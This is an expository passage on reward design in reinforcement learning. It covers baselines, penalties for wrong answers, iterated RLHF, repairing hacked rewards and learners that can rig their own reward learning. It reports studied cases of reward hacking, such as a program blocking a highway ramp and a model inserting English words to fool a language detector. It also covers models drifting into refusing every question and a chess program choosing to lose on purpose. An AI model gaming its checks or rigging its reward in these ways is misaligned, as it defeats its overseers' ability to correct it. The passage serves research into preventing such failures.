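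The baseline does not change the average update, because its contributions cancel across all the options the learner might draw. Researchers therefore valued baselines mostly for reducing random variation between updates. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that a baseline can also determine which option the learner ends up with.

Suppose one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. With a baseline of −1, *r* − *b* is 2 for the better option and 1 for the worse one. Both values are positive, so whichever option the learner draws becomes more likely. With a baseline of 0.5, the values are 0.5 and −0.5, and every draw shifts probability towards the better option. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour *committal* and the second *non-committal*.

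Their main results concern natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability π(*a*) of the option drawn:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\frac{r(a) - b}{\pi(a)}$$

Here θ<sub>*a*</sub> is the option's logit and α is the step size. The division removes the factor that makes the logits of rare options move slowly under the ordinary softmax update. It also increases the effect of an unlucky draw.

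For the two options above, Chung and colleagues proved that any fixed negative baseline, with any fixed step size, leaves a positive probability that the learner draws the worse option forever. Suppose the learner starts with even probabilities, a baseline of −1 and a step size of 1. Its chance of drawing the worse option is 0.5 at first, 0.88 after one such draw, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three. The chance of never drawing the better option is the product of these probabilities over all draws, or about 41%. With a step size of 0.1, it is about 0.2%, although the learner may also draw the better option a few times and get stuck on the worse one later.

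They also simulated this case with a baseline of −1, using 100 runs of 200 steps for each of three step sizes. The learner ended on the worse option in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

A second result separates the baseline's effect from that of random variation. The baseline that minimises variation is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of drawing the better option. If *p* = 0.2, the baseline is 0.8, so drawing the better option raises its logit by (1 − 0.8)/0.2 = 1 step, and drawing the worse option lowers its logit by 0.8/0.8 = 1 step. Either draw moves the learner the same distance in the right direction.

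Baselines equally far above and below 1 − *p* produce equally variable updates, but they don't lead to the same behaviour. If the baseline is more than 1 below 1 − *p*, the learner can settle permanently on the worse option. If it is less than 1 away on either side, the learner's probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. If it is 1 or more above, the proof shows only that this probability will get arbitrarily close to 1 at some point, and it may later fall.

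#### A baseline that is too low for the second-best option

With three options, even the baseline that minimises variation can cause lock-in. In Chung and colleagues' counterexample, the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, and this baseline is about 0.57 if the learner starts with equal probabilities. The second option's reward of 0.7 is above the baseline, so drawing it makes it more likely. As the option comes to dominate, the baseline falls towards 0.5. The option's reward then exceeds the baseline by more, so further draws keep reinforcing it. Chung and colleagues proved that the learner can go on drawing it forever.

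Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this. With a baseline of 0.85, the second option scores 0.15 below it and the best option 0.15 above, so every draw favours the best option. The learner then finds that option with probability 1, even though its updates vary more. But a developer would have to know the two highest rewards in advance to choose such a baseline.

The policy's average reward is a more practical baseline. Suppose the three options have probabilities of 5%, 90% and 5%. The average reward is then 0.68, and the second option's reward is only 0.02 higher. It is 0.19 higher than the baseline that minimises variation, which is about 0.51. As the policy puts more probability on one option, the average approaches that option's reward and reinforcement of that option weakens.

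Chung and colleagues simulated this example with the best option starting at a probability of only 0.6%. Some runs settled on the 0.7 option with the baseline that minimises variation, and some did with a baseline 0.5 lower. None of the 15 runs settled on it with a baseline 0.5 higher than the variation-minimising one, or with the average reward as the baseline, though progress with the average was slow.

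A similar pattern appeared when a program had to cross a grid of four rooms to find the best of three goals. With the lowest baseline, it got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. With higher baselines, it earned more reward and kept more variety in its choices, but didn't fully converge on the best route.

#### How fast a learner commits

The *committal rate* measures how fast the total probability of all other options shrinks if the learner draws the same option every time. The rate is 1 if that probability shrinks like 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, 2 if it shrinks like 1/*t*², and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

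Suppose the learner picks the better option with probability 1/2 at first, and this probability halves after every miss. The chance of missing it forever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. If the probability instead falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of missing it for *T* steps in a row is 1/(*T* + 1), which approaches zero as *T* grows.

According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), natural policy gradient can fail when all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, because an unlucky run of draws makes the other options' probability shrink exponentially, and the learner may never draw the best one. With the average reward as the baseline, their probability shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/*t*, so the learner converges on the best option for the same reason as in the proof by Mei and colleagues. The variance of the updates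 is unbounded with or without this baseline, so reduced variance can't explain the difference.

This guarantee is hard to apply in practice when rewards are noisy, because the step size in the theorem depends on the true average rewards, which the learner doesn't know.

Chung and colleagues found another way to ensure convergence with any bounded baseline. The learner draws options from a separate distribution that gives each one enough probability, and corrects its updates for the difference between that distribution and its own policy. The minimum probability can decline over time, as long as it does so more slowly than 1/√*t*. This works because the learner keeps trying every option, whether or not any reward is negative.

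Ordinary policy gradient is less vulnerable to lock-in from a low baseline. Chung and colleagues proved that, with two options, it converges on the better one for any baseline if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. In their simulations, however, it could still stay near the worse option for a long time when the baseline was negative.

### Penalties for wrong answers

When a program can check answers, as in mathematics, developers often give right answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained some models only on their own right answers and others only on their own wrong ones. They called the second method *negative sample reinforcement*.

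Training only on right answers amounts to giving right answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, while training only on wrong answers amounts to rewards of 0 and −1. These rewards differ by a constant, so the average update over all possible answers to a question is the same. Lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the total probability of right ones by the same amount. In practice the model learns from a limited sample of answers, where the constant acts as a baseline.

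Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampling eight answers per problem in each round. They measured *pass@k*, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A high score at *k* = 1 means the model is usually right, while a high score at *k* = 256 means it can still find a right answer to most problems given enough attempts. The baseline column below shows the baseline each method is equivalent to using if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

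| Training | Baseline | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 0 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 1 | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 0.91 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | Group average | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

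Training only on penalties for wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO did, and the model could still solve as many MATH problems in 256 attempts as before training. Training only on right answers lowered the share of problems solved in 256 attempts by 5.7 points. It also made entropy fall quickly, whereas penalties kept it close to its original level. Chung and colleagues' work would predict this pattern, in which the lowest baseline causes the strongest commitment.

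The differences on AIME are less reliable, since the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% is only two extra questions.

#### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain their results by analysing how one update changes the model's next-token logits. Penalising a wrong token with probability π lowers its logit in proportion to π(1 − π) and raises every other token's logit in proportion to π times that token's own probability. If the wrong token has a probability of 0.5 and two others have 0.4 and 0.1, the three logits change in proportion to −0.25, +0.2 and +0.05.

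Penalising a wrong answer moves its probability mainly to answers the model was already likely to give. If these include several good solutions, penalties preserve them, whereas rewarding one takes probability from the others. Penalties also stop changing the model once it no longer makes mistakes, while rewards for right answers can keep narrowing the range of answers it gives.

The same mechanism limits how much penalties can raise the probability of a neglected option. In this example, a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a logit increase proportional to only 0.0005. A mediocre answer that passes the check receives no penalty, so training does not push the model towards an excellent one. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining what a model already knows.

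Their second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without long reasoning first, and they trained it with that reasoning switched off. Penalties alone brought out an ability the model already had, raising its score on MATH to 94.0% on one attempt, close to the 94.5% it achieved with reasoning switched on. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement.

Both models come from the Qwen family, whose accuracy gains are harder to interpret because of the dispute over random rewards. Zhu and colleagues' starting score of 63.2% is close to the corrected figure for a similar test, so an understated baseline probably doesn't explain their result. The loss of variety is more informative than the gain in accuracy because it appears in a comparison between two ways of training the same model.

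Later work confirms the effect on variety but questions how widely the other benefits apply. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that training on right answers alone quickly reduced entropy, while training on wrong answers kept it higher. But at 32 attempts, penalties alone only matched a standard method that used both kinds of answer. The paper concludes that Zhu and colleagues' finding holds for certain models, and that using only one kind of answer harms reasoning.

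Heavy penalties can also make training unstable. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer doesn't ensure that the probability goes to a right one. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs with identical settings that gave extra weight to wrong answers. One remained fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about 78 steps, and the number of questions on which every attempt failed eventually rose above 110. The difference shows that chance can determine whether a run collapses, though two runs are too few to show how common this is.

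The kind of mistake may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to produce plausible mistakes.

### When the constant cancels

Subtracting a constant from every reward has no effect if the training method then subtracts the average. GRPO does this for each group of answers to the same question, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

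$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. With rewards of 0 and −1, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is still 0.43, so the results are the same. Rewards of +1 and −1 also give the same results, because the division cancels the larger gap. Replacing 0 with −1 for wrong answers therefore doesn't change the updates that come from the reward.

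If all eight answers are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal, whether each answer earns 0, −1 or −100. *MENTOR* (2026) gives the example of a model that might answer "No" four times to a question about sets of real numbers, each time for a different bad reason. Training on that question stops, even though the model is making a systematic mistake. A raw penalty of −1 with no centring would at least make "No" less likely. *MENTOR* instead collects the failed attempts and uses them to diagnose what the model has misunderstood.

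### When a penalty makes stopping worthwhile

A constant penalty per step can also change which behaviour is best if the learner controls how many steps it takes. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery that takes 20 steps, or can switch itself off in one step and earn 0. If the developer subtracts 1 per step to encourage the robot to try new routes, delivering earns 10 − 20 = −10 and switching off earns −1. Switching off is now the better choice, and the robot will choose it more reliably the better it learns.

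Sun and colleagues' result doesn't cover this case, because *b*/(1 − γ) is the same for every action only if the task never ends. When episodes vary in length, a penalty per step lowers the total reward of longer episodes more. In this example, delivery remains the better choice only while the penalty is below about 0.53 per step. The penalty doesn't cause this problem in a maze where reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, because the agent can then end early only by finding a short route.

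Language models can face a similar choice. If each word subtracts 0.001 from the reward and a right answer adds 1, a 2,000-word chain of reasoning that is right 90% of the time scores −1.1 on average. A ten-word guess that is right 20% of the time scores 0.19.

Refusing to answer can serve as the early exit. Some developers try to discourage made-up answers by giving +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A model that maximised its expected reward would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ). *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) proves that policy-gradient training can instead lead a model towards refusing every question, including those it can answer well.

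Suppose λ = 4.5, so that answering has a positive expected reward only when the model is more than 82% likely to be right. A model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 50% of the time on the others. Its average reward for answering is 0.45 on the first half and −1.75 on the second. The best policy answers only the first half and averages 0.225 over all questions. But answering everything averages −0.65, so if training mainly changes the model's general willingness to answer, that willingness falls. The average reward rises to 0 as the model stops answering, so the training curve looks like progress.

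After that, the model answers so rarely that it gets little evidence about which questions are worth answering. Che and colleagues show that it can escape, but only after a very long time, so this is a stall rather than lock-in. The collapse happens only if answering every question loses reward on average and the questions share parameters in a particular way. If the model had a separate logit for each question, it would learn to answer the right ones.

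In their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering, but started again late in the run. Their remedy is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and to withhold low-confidence answers only when people use it.

GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. If seven of eight sampled responses are refusals and the eighth is a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 4.5. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, training therefore encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, instead of the 82% that λ = 4.5 would otherwise require.

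### When the penalty is a mistake

A penalty can also create the lock-in it was supposed to prevent. The earlier learner had a step size of 0.1, optimistic starting estimates of 0, and payoffs of 0 and −1. If a faulty sensor records −10 on the better machine's first play, that machine's estimate falls to −1. The worse machine never returns less than −1, so its estimate, which started at 0, always stays above −1. The learner therefore never tries the better machine again, even if the sensor works correctly from then on.

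A smaller error only causes a delay. If the sensor had recorded −2, the estimate would have fallen to −0.2, and three failures in a row would have lowered the worse machine's estimate below that, to −0.27. Optimistic starting estimates protect an option only while no single penalty can push its estimate below the level its rivals' estimates can fall to. Limiting the size of penalties would restore that protection here.

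One mistaken penalty produces the hot stove effect, which forcing the model to try the answer again would correct. A checker that makes the same mistake every time is harder to correct for, because it penalises the answer again on each retrial. These repeated penalties can still help if the answer is common and mediocre, as in the previous section, but they would also eliminate an excellent answer.

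*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme case in which a checker marked every answer written in English as wrong, so almost all correct answers failed at first. A Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. After a delay, both models improved at the task because they could still produce some correct answers that the checker accepted. If a checker marked every answer in a whole subject as wrong, the model would have no accepted answers to learn from, and training in that subject could at best plateau.

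## Revising the reward during training

If a checker wrongly rejects every answer in a subject, correcting the checker may not be enough to correct the language model. The mistake can remain in the comparisons that a reward model learned from and in the policy that training has already produced.

Suppose short answers deserve a reward of 7 and long-winded ones 5, but an early reward model scored the long-winded ones higher, and after training on it the language model gives a short answer only once in 10,000 times. The developers then correct the reward model completely. Under the softmax update described earlier, with one logit for each kind of answer, the language model takes about 2,500 units of time to reach half short answers. A model that starts with an even split between short and long-winded answers reaches 90% short answers in about three. Both models train on the same corrected reward,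 so the delay comes entirely from the policy's starting point.

Old comparisons can be just as hard to overcome. Suppose hurried judges preferred the long-winded answer in 80 of 100 early comparisons, and more careful judges now prefer the short answer 70% of the time. If the developers fit a reward model to both sets, they need more than 150 new comparisons before short answers score higher. They would need far fewer if they discarded the old ones, but they would also lose whatever the hurried judges got right about other kinds of answers.

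### One round of iterated RLHF

Iterated RLHF repeats the whole process of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training a policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe a round as follows:

1. The current language model writes two answers to each of a set of instructions.
2. A judge marks the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers decide whether to train on the new comparisons alone or to include earlier ones.
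4. They train a new reward model on these comparisons, beginning from the same initial network every time.
5. They decide whether to optimise the new reward model's score or to combine it with scores from earlier reward models.
6. They choose which policy to start from. It can be the base model (the one that existed before any reinforcement learning), the policy from the last round, or something in between.
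7. They train that policy with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and subtract a KL penalty, which is a cost that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

The trained policy then writes the answers for the next round.

Judges compare the policy's newest answers, so each round corrects the scores for the kinds of answer the policy now gives. This mostly corrects overestimates, as the earlier table of persistent errors showed.

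### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeating the process stops over-optimisation or only delays it. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model as both the judge and the source of the gold reward. Theirs had 7 billion parameters, the language model had 410 million, and the reward models trained on the judge's labels had 70 million or 160 million.

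Each round used comparisons for 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of each method with eight random seeds, except for one combination that had four seeds. They measured results on 2,000 held-out instructions. The KL penalty did little to hold the policy back, since it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward at a KL divergence of 200.

| Choice | Options compared | Result |
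|---|---|---|
| Comparisons to train on | The newest round; a fixed number sampled from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward to optimise | The newest reward model; the average score of all of them; the lowest score; one network with averaged parameters | Averaging made little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | The base model; the last round's policy; a blend of the last round's starting and final policies | The base model was the most robust |

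In the first round, the gold score fell from positive to negative once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. Zero is an arbitrary point on this scale, but the fall is still a loss. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the base model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the developers trained on. Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

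The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained in every method. Average scores also made the reward models look better than they were, because two reward models can have the same average while disagreeing about the few highest-scoring answers, which optimisation favours. Wolf and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same average and spread, and compared their full distributions. The distributions moved apart again at high divergence in every round, most quickly in the first.

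Keeping all the comparisons worked partly because it provided more data. Gao and colleagues had already found that reward models trained on more comparisons resist over-optimisation for longer. It also worked because the same frozen network judged every round, so a comparison from the first round was as trustworthy as one from the fourth. Human judges may change their minds or receive better instructions, in which case old comparisons can preserve earlier mistakes, as in the example of the hurried judges.

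Using several reward models helped more when each was larger. By the fourth round, taking the average or the lowest score from reward models with 160 million parameters gave results close to those from keeping all the comparisons. But each extra reward model takes more memory and time, because it has to score every answer during training.

### When a better reward doesn't rescue the policy

The starting policy had the most striking effect. When each round continued from the last round's policy, the policy over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A version that sampled comparisons the same way but restarted from the base model each round improved in every round.

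Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy. After thousands of steps, the policy writes much the same answer every time, so a better reward has little variety to select from. The same problem arose in the short-answers example, where the reward was right but the policy hardly ever produced high-reward answers.

A second cause may be that the policy also writes the answers that the judge compares. If both answers in every pair are bad, the judge can show only which is less bad, and the next reward model learns little about good answers. The continued and restarted policies therefore had different reward models as well as different starting points. Training both from their different starting points against the same reward model would separate these effects. *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* describes a worse possibility, in which feedback on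 low-quality, high-scoring answers reinforces the errors that made them score highly.

Four rounds are too few to show whether the failed policies were locked in or only stalled. With some probability left on better answers, the policies might eventually have recovered if trained longer against a good reward. The difference may not matter much to a developer with a limited budget.

As a partial remedy, Wolf and colleagues blended the parameters of each round's starting and final policies to produce the starting policy for the next round. This undid part of the previous round's training while keeping some of its gains. The average gold score rose from round to round, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

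Restarting from the base model avoids the problem by discarding the old policy. Only the comparisons and the reward models carry over, and each round trains a new policy for the same 6,000 steps. If the last policy was good, this wastes useful training and limits how good the next one can become. Wolf and colleagues suspect that blending could match or overtake restarting after more rounds, since it improved considerably with the larger reward models, but they did not run the experiment long enough to find out.

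The models were small, so these results don't show that a much larger one would recover as poorly. Even so, keeping a copy of the base model is an easy precaution, since a corrected reward may not undo the training that came before it.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Not every proxy comes from comparisons. For tasks such as driving or dosing insulin, an engineer often writes the reward by hand, watches what the trained program does, and edits the reward when the program exploits it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the editing. They leave the hand-written reward in place and learn a correction *g* from human preferences:

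$$\text{repaired reward} = \text{hand-written reward} + g$$

A neural network computes *g* for each step of the task. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current repaired reward and pairs complete runs of that policy with runs of a *reference policy*, which might be an older system or an imitation of human behaviour. A person marks the better run in each pair, and the method refits *g* to all the preferences collected so far.

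Preferences alone don't determine how to correct the reward. Suppose the hand-written reward for traffic control is average speed. The trained cars block a highway on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic fast and earns 10 points. The reference policy lets other cars merge and earns 6. A person prefers the reference run. The method could fix the ranking by taking 5 points from the blocking run or by adding 5 to the reference run. Adding points would be riskier, because the reference policy may also drive badly in other ways, and those habits would earn extra reward.

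Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two terms to the usual loss. Writing *g*(τ) for the total correction over a run τ, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

The first part measures how badly the repaired reward fits the preferences. The λ₁ term penalises any correction to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranked correctly. For pairs it ranked wrongly, the λ₂ term penalises changes to the preferred run's reward, which favours lowering the other run's reward instead. Adding 5 points to the reference run would incur a penalty of 25λ₂ for that pair, while subtracting 5 from the blocking run would incur none.

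This suits rewards that err mainly by scoring something too high. Both weights shrink over the rounds, so the method can eventually raise scores that were too low if the preferences support the change.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks known for producing this kind of exploitation:

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | What the program learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Set lockdown rules in a pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict rules even when infections were low |
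| Give insulin to a diabetic patient | Favours low financial cost | Save money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Control cars at a highway on-ramp | Measures average speed instead of journey time | Block the ramp |
| Water tomatoes on a small grid | Counts tomatoes as watered if the program stands at a sprinkler | Leave some tomatoes dry |

The reference policies were mediocre. The pandemic policy, for instance, imitated real government decisions, and the tomato policy had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. The simulated preferences came from the true reward with some random noise, and each method was run with three random seeds.

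Within the preference limit, the repair method matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction with the ordinary loss, and training on the hand-written reward while staying close to the reference policy. After two corrections, the repair method was already well ahead on every task except traffic control, where it tied with learning from scratch. It also outperformed the reference policy on every task.

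Both parts of the method contributed. With the ordinary loss, results were lower and less stable because the repaired reward began to favour the reference policy's mistakes. Rival methods that used the new loss but didn't focus on contrasting the current policy with the reference needed more preferences on every task except traffic control. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since the method did at least as well as its rivals even when that policy was randomly initialised.

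Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, people have compared the two policies' runs, and the repaired reward matches their judgments. If the reference policy were better, it would earn more repaired reward, but training has already found the policy that earns the most. The proof assumes that people judge without error and that the data include every possible pair of runs. It also guarantees no more than the reference policy's level of performance, which is very little if that policy is random.

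Once the repairs stop, a repaired reward is a fixed proxy again. New policies trained on it reliably did well. Longer training did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made the results worse in the insulin task.

### When the proxy leaves something out

If an engineer forgets the political damage that lockdowns can do, the reward omits it entirely rather than giving it the wrong weight, and nothing in the reward discourages the program from causing it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission does serious harm and when regular corrections by a person can prevent it.

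Their model describes the world by *L* attributes that a person cares about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot's proxy includes only some of these attributes.

Their example is a video recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

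Suppose the recommender starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises until it reaches 20, with all four at 5. The recommender continues because the proxy is still rising. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the others at 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than the starting total.

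Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If diversity, which the proxy omits, were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase revenue, so the optimisation would not have converged.

How bad this is depends on how low the minimum is. A second theorem says that optimising any such proxy pushes true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For example, let true utility be *x* + *y*, the proxy be *x*, and the resource limit be *e<sup>x</sup>* + *e<sup>y</sup>* ≤ 2, with both attributes starting at 0. The robot can never raise *x* above about 0.69, but it keeps lowering *y* to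 get closer. Raising *x* from 0 to 0.5 lowers true utility from 0 to about −0.5, and raising *x* from 0.5 to 0.69 lowers it further to about −4.4.

#### What regular updates require

If a person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, the outcome can be much better. The person should choose the attributes where resources currently do the most good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this an attribute's *sensitivity*:

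$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

The numerator is how much true utility *U* rises with a small increase in attribute *i*, and the denominator is how much of the resource *C* that increase uses. For the recommender, the sensitivity is 1/(2*s<sub>i</sub>*), which at the start is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being. The original proxy was therefore a good choice at first, but it became a bad one when the four attributes became equal. A person who checked then could have stopped with a total of 20.

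The person can also recover from a late check. Suppose they don't check until revenue and engagement have reached 6 each, by which point diversity and well-being have fallen to 3.7 each and the total is 19.5. Diversity and well-being now have the higher sensitivity, so the person makes them the new proxy, and the recommender moves all four back towards 5.

The theorem guarantees improvement only if the robot avoids wasting resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks, and leaves the person able to change the proxy. A wasteful robot could destroy most of the diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe response is to switch it off at once.

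The person must know the current state of every attribute, including those omitted from the proxy, and how much each matters. This is difficult, since designers may have left out community well-being because they couldn't measure it.

Even when these conditions hold, the guaranteed improvement can end early. The recommender might draw only on diversity and leave well-being unchanged. Revenue, engagement and diversity then all reach about 4.1 while well-being stays at 7, for a total of 19.4. With three attributes now equally sensitive, no proxy containing two of them is clearly the right one, so the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can still reach 20 by always trading the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one, but only if the robot can hold every other attribute constant.

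### An action that nobody can undo

The late check worked because the recommender could move resources back. In the model, the states the robot can reach never depend on its earlier actions, so the proofs assume that every loss is recoverable.

Suppose instead that the recommender permanently deletes all videos from small channels to make room for advertising, and diversity drops to 0 in one step. At the next check, the person sees the damage and changes the proxy. The best available state now has revenue, engagement and well-being at 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3. Further updates can help the recommender reach that state but can't recover the other 2.7 points.

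The speed condition would exclude this case, because the recommender changed too much between checks, but it doesn't protect against slow, permanent losses. If diversity and well-being fall gradually and can never rise again, a person who checks when they have reached 3.7 is left with a total of 19.5. The same late check did no lasting harm when the recommender could reverse its steps.

Irreversible actions therefore need to be judged before the robot takes them. Another option is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy doesn't include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy gives the correct weights to the attributes it includes. But this rule requires a full list of what to leave alone, and it can rule out useful trade-offs. For example, a recommender that starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and must keep diversity and well-being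 at 7 can't improve the total.

Training a language model is usually easier to reverse than deleting videos. Wolf and colleagues could restart from the base model because they had kept a copy. But restarting from a copy wouldn't undo anything a model had already done outside training.

### When nobody judges the neglected answers

Even unlimited retraining with perfect judges can fail to correct an underestimate. In the earlier example of a retrained proxy, short answers deserved 7 but kept a score of 4 because the policy had stopped writing them.

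Wolf and colleagues mention a theory of models that influence the data they later learn from, where a reward model is *stable* if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on the results leaves it unchanged. They point out that the usual proof that retraining reaches a stable point doesn't cover iterated RLHF, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy. Reaching a stable point wouldn't be enough anyway, because a stable reward model can still be wrong about the best answer, as the scores that kept short answers at 4 are.

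Restarting from the base model doesn't solve this on its own. In Wolf and colleagues' procedure, the trained policy writes the answers for the next comparisons, so the judges don't see the base model's answers again after the first round. If the base model gives some excellent kind of answer once in 10,000 times, the judges have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one among the 2,000 answers in that round. If the first reward model underrates that kind of answer, training makes it even rarer in later rounds. The reward model might score it correctly by generalising from similar answers, but the procedure doesn't ensure this.

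The judges have to be shown the missing answers. The reference policy in the repair method supplies some of them, because one run in each pair comes from it instead of the policy under training, but it can't supply behaviour that neither policy shows. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also describe a version that can choose other policies to compare. Among all policies that might still be the best, it picks those whose difference in reward is most uncertain. They prove that this version's average loss per round approaches zero if a run's true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They left this step out of their experiments because identifying those policies was intractable for tasks as complex as theirs.

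## Learners that can influence or resist the revision

So far, developers have decided when to revise a reward and what evidence to use, and the learner has trained on the result. A learner that acts in the world while still learning its reward can affect that evidence. It might choose whom to ask, avoid asking, or disregard the answer. More opportunities for correction may not help if the learner expects more reward from avoiding them.

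### Choosing which reward to learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer from whichever parent the child asks determines which career it should pursue. The child can earn a reward of 10 if it should be a banker but only 1 if it should be a doctor, because medicine is harder to do well in. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it will ask its mother. It has then chosen its reward by choosing which parent to ask, while appearing to learn it.

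In their model, a reward-learning process looks at everything the learner has done and observed, and gives a probability to each possible reward function. The process is *riggable* if the learner's policy can change the average reward function that it expects to end up with. Writing *h* for a complete history, *R* for a reward function and π for the policy, this average is

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

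An unriggable process gives the same average for every policy, from any point in the history onwards. The child's process is riggable because asking the mother gives the banker reward with certainty and asking the father gives the doctor reward.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the correct reward, so that the learner's actions can only reveal it. Otherwise the process is *influenceable*. Which description fits the child depends on what it believes about its parents:

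| The child's belief | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | No | No |

In the middle case, the child expects a 50% chance of each answer from either parent, so it can't make either answer more likely by choosing which parent to ask. But if the parents disagree, that choice still determines its career.

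Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a learner that is only finding out a fact can't expect the evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. The converse holds in a limited sense. Armstrong and colleagues proved that any unriggable process has the same average rewards, and so the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The equivalent process can be strange, and in the middle case it sets the reward to 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward whenever both parents would say "banker".

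An unriggable process can therefore still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

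#### Pointless questions and refusing to ask

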